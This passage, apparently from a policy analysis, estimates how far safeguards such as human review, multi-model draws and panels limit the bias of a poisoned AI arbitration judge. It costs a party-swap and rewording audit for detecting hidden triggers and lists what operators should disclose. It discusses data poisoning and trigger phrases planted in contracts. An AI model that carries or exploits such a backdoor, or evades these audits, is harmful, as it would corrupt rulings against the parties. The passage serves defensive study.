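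How much the other safeguards help depends on assumptions that nobody has tested on a poisoned judge. The following figures assume that a fifth of cases are close and that a ten-point bias in those cases produces a two-point shift overall. The figures for panels also assume that votes are independent and that close cases could go either way.

| Safeguard | Further assumption | Remaining shift | Worth per year |
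| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human review of drafts | Reviewers correct a quarter of the biased rulings | 1.5 points | $750,000 |
| Random draw from five models | One is poisoned | 0.4 points | $200,000 |
| Random draw from five models | All share the poison | 2 points | $1 million |
| Panel of three | One is poisoned | 1 point | $500,000 |
| Panel of three | All share the poison | 3 points | $1.5 million |
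| Cap of $10,000 per claim | The company still has 1,000 eligible claims | 2 points | $200,000 |

By the earlier sample-size formula, the audit needs about 240 close cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the bias, even if 30% of rulings change when the company's name does. With ordinary cases, it would need about 2,000 if 10% of rulings change. An archive of 1,500 awards, the number the AAA used, would contain about 300 close cases if a fifth are close. But cases already used to train the judge can't provide a fair test, so the operator should set some aside before training.

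If three arbitrators each spend an hour on each of the 240 cases at $400 an hour, the labour costs $288,000. Running each case in four versions, five times each, adds 4,800 runs, or $9,600 at an assumed $2 per run. The total is about $300 per dispute in the first year, or 12% of a $2,500 filing cost. Later audits would cost much less if the operator keeps the cases secret, because it can then reuse them on the next version of the AI judge.

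With that audit, the operator could reasonably let the AI draft these awards, provided that a human signs every award and decides a tenth of the cases without seeing the draft. If the operator always rejects a model when it detects a bias, an 80% chance of detection cuts the company's expected gain from $1 million to $200,000, and few of the web routes would then be worth paying for. The audit could still miss a trigger that the company hasn't yet put in its contracts, so the operator should repeat the rewording tests on recent files. An operator that can't afford the audit should let the AI summarise documents and leave this company's cases to human arbitrators.

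### What an operator should publish

Parties can't consent sensibly to a judge they know nothing about. At a minimum, an operator should publish:

- the model's developer and exact version, and the date of every change
- who supplied the past cases and labelled examples, and what share came from parties that appear before the judge
- the results of party-swap and rewording tests for each version, with the number of cases, how the operator chose them, and the smallest bias the test could reliably detect
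- how often human reviewers change the outcome, how often they disagree when they haven't seen the draft, and which side benefits
- win rates for frequent parties under each version, without names if confidentiality requires it
- known faults, as the AAA already does in its release notes, and whether they affected any awards
- the conditions under which the operator will reopen old cases if someone discovers that the judge was poisoned
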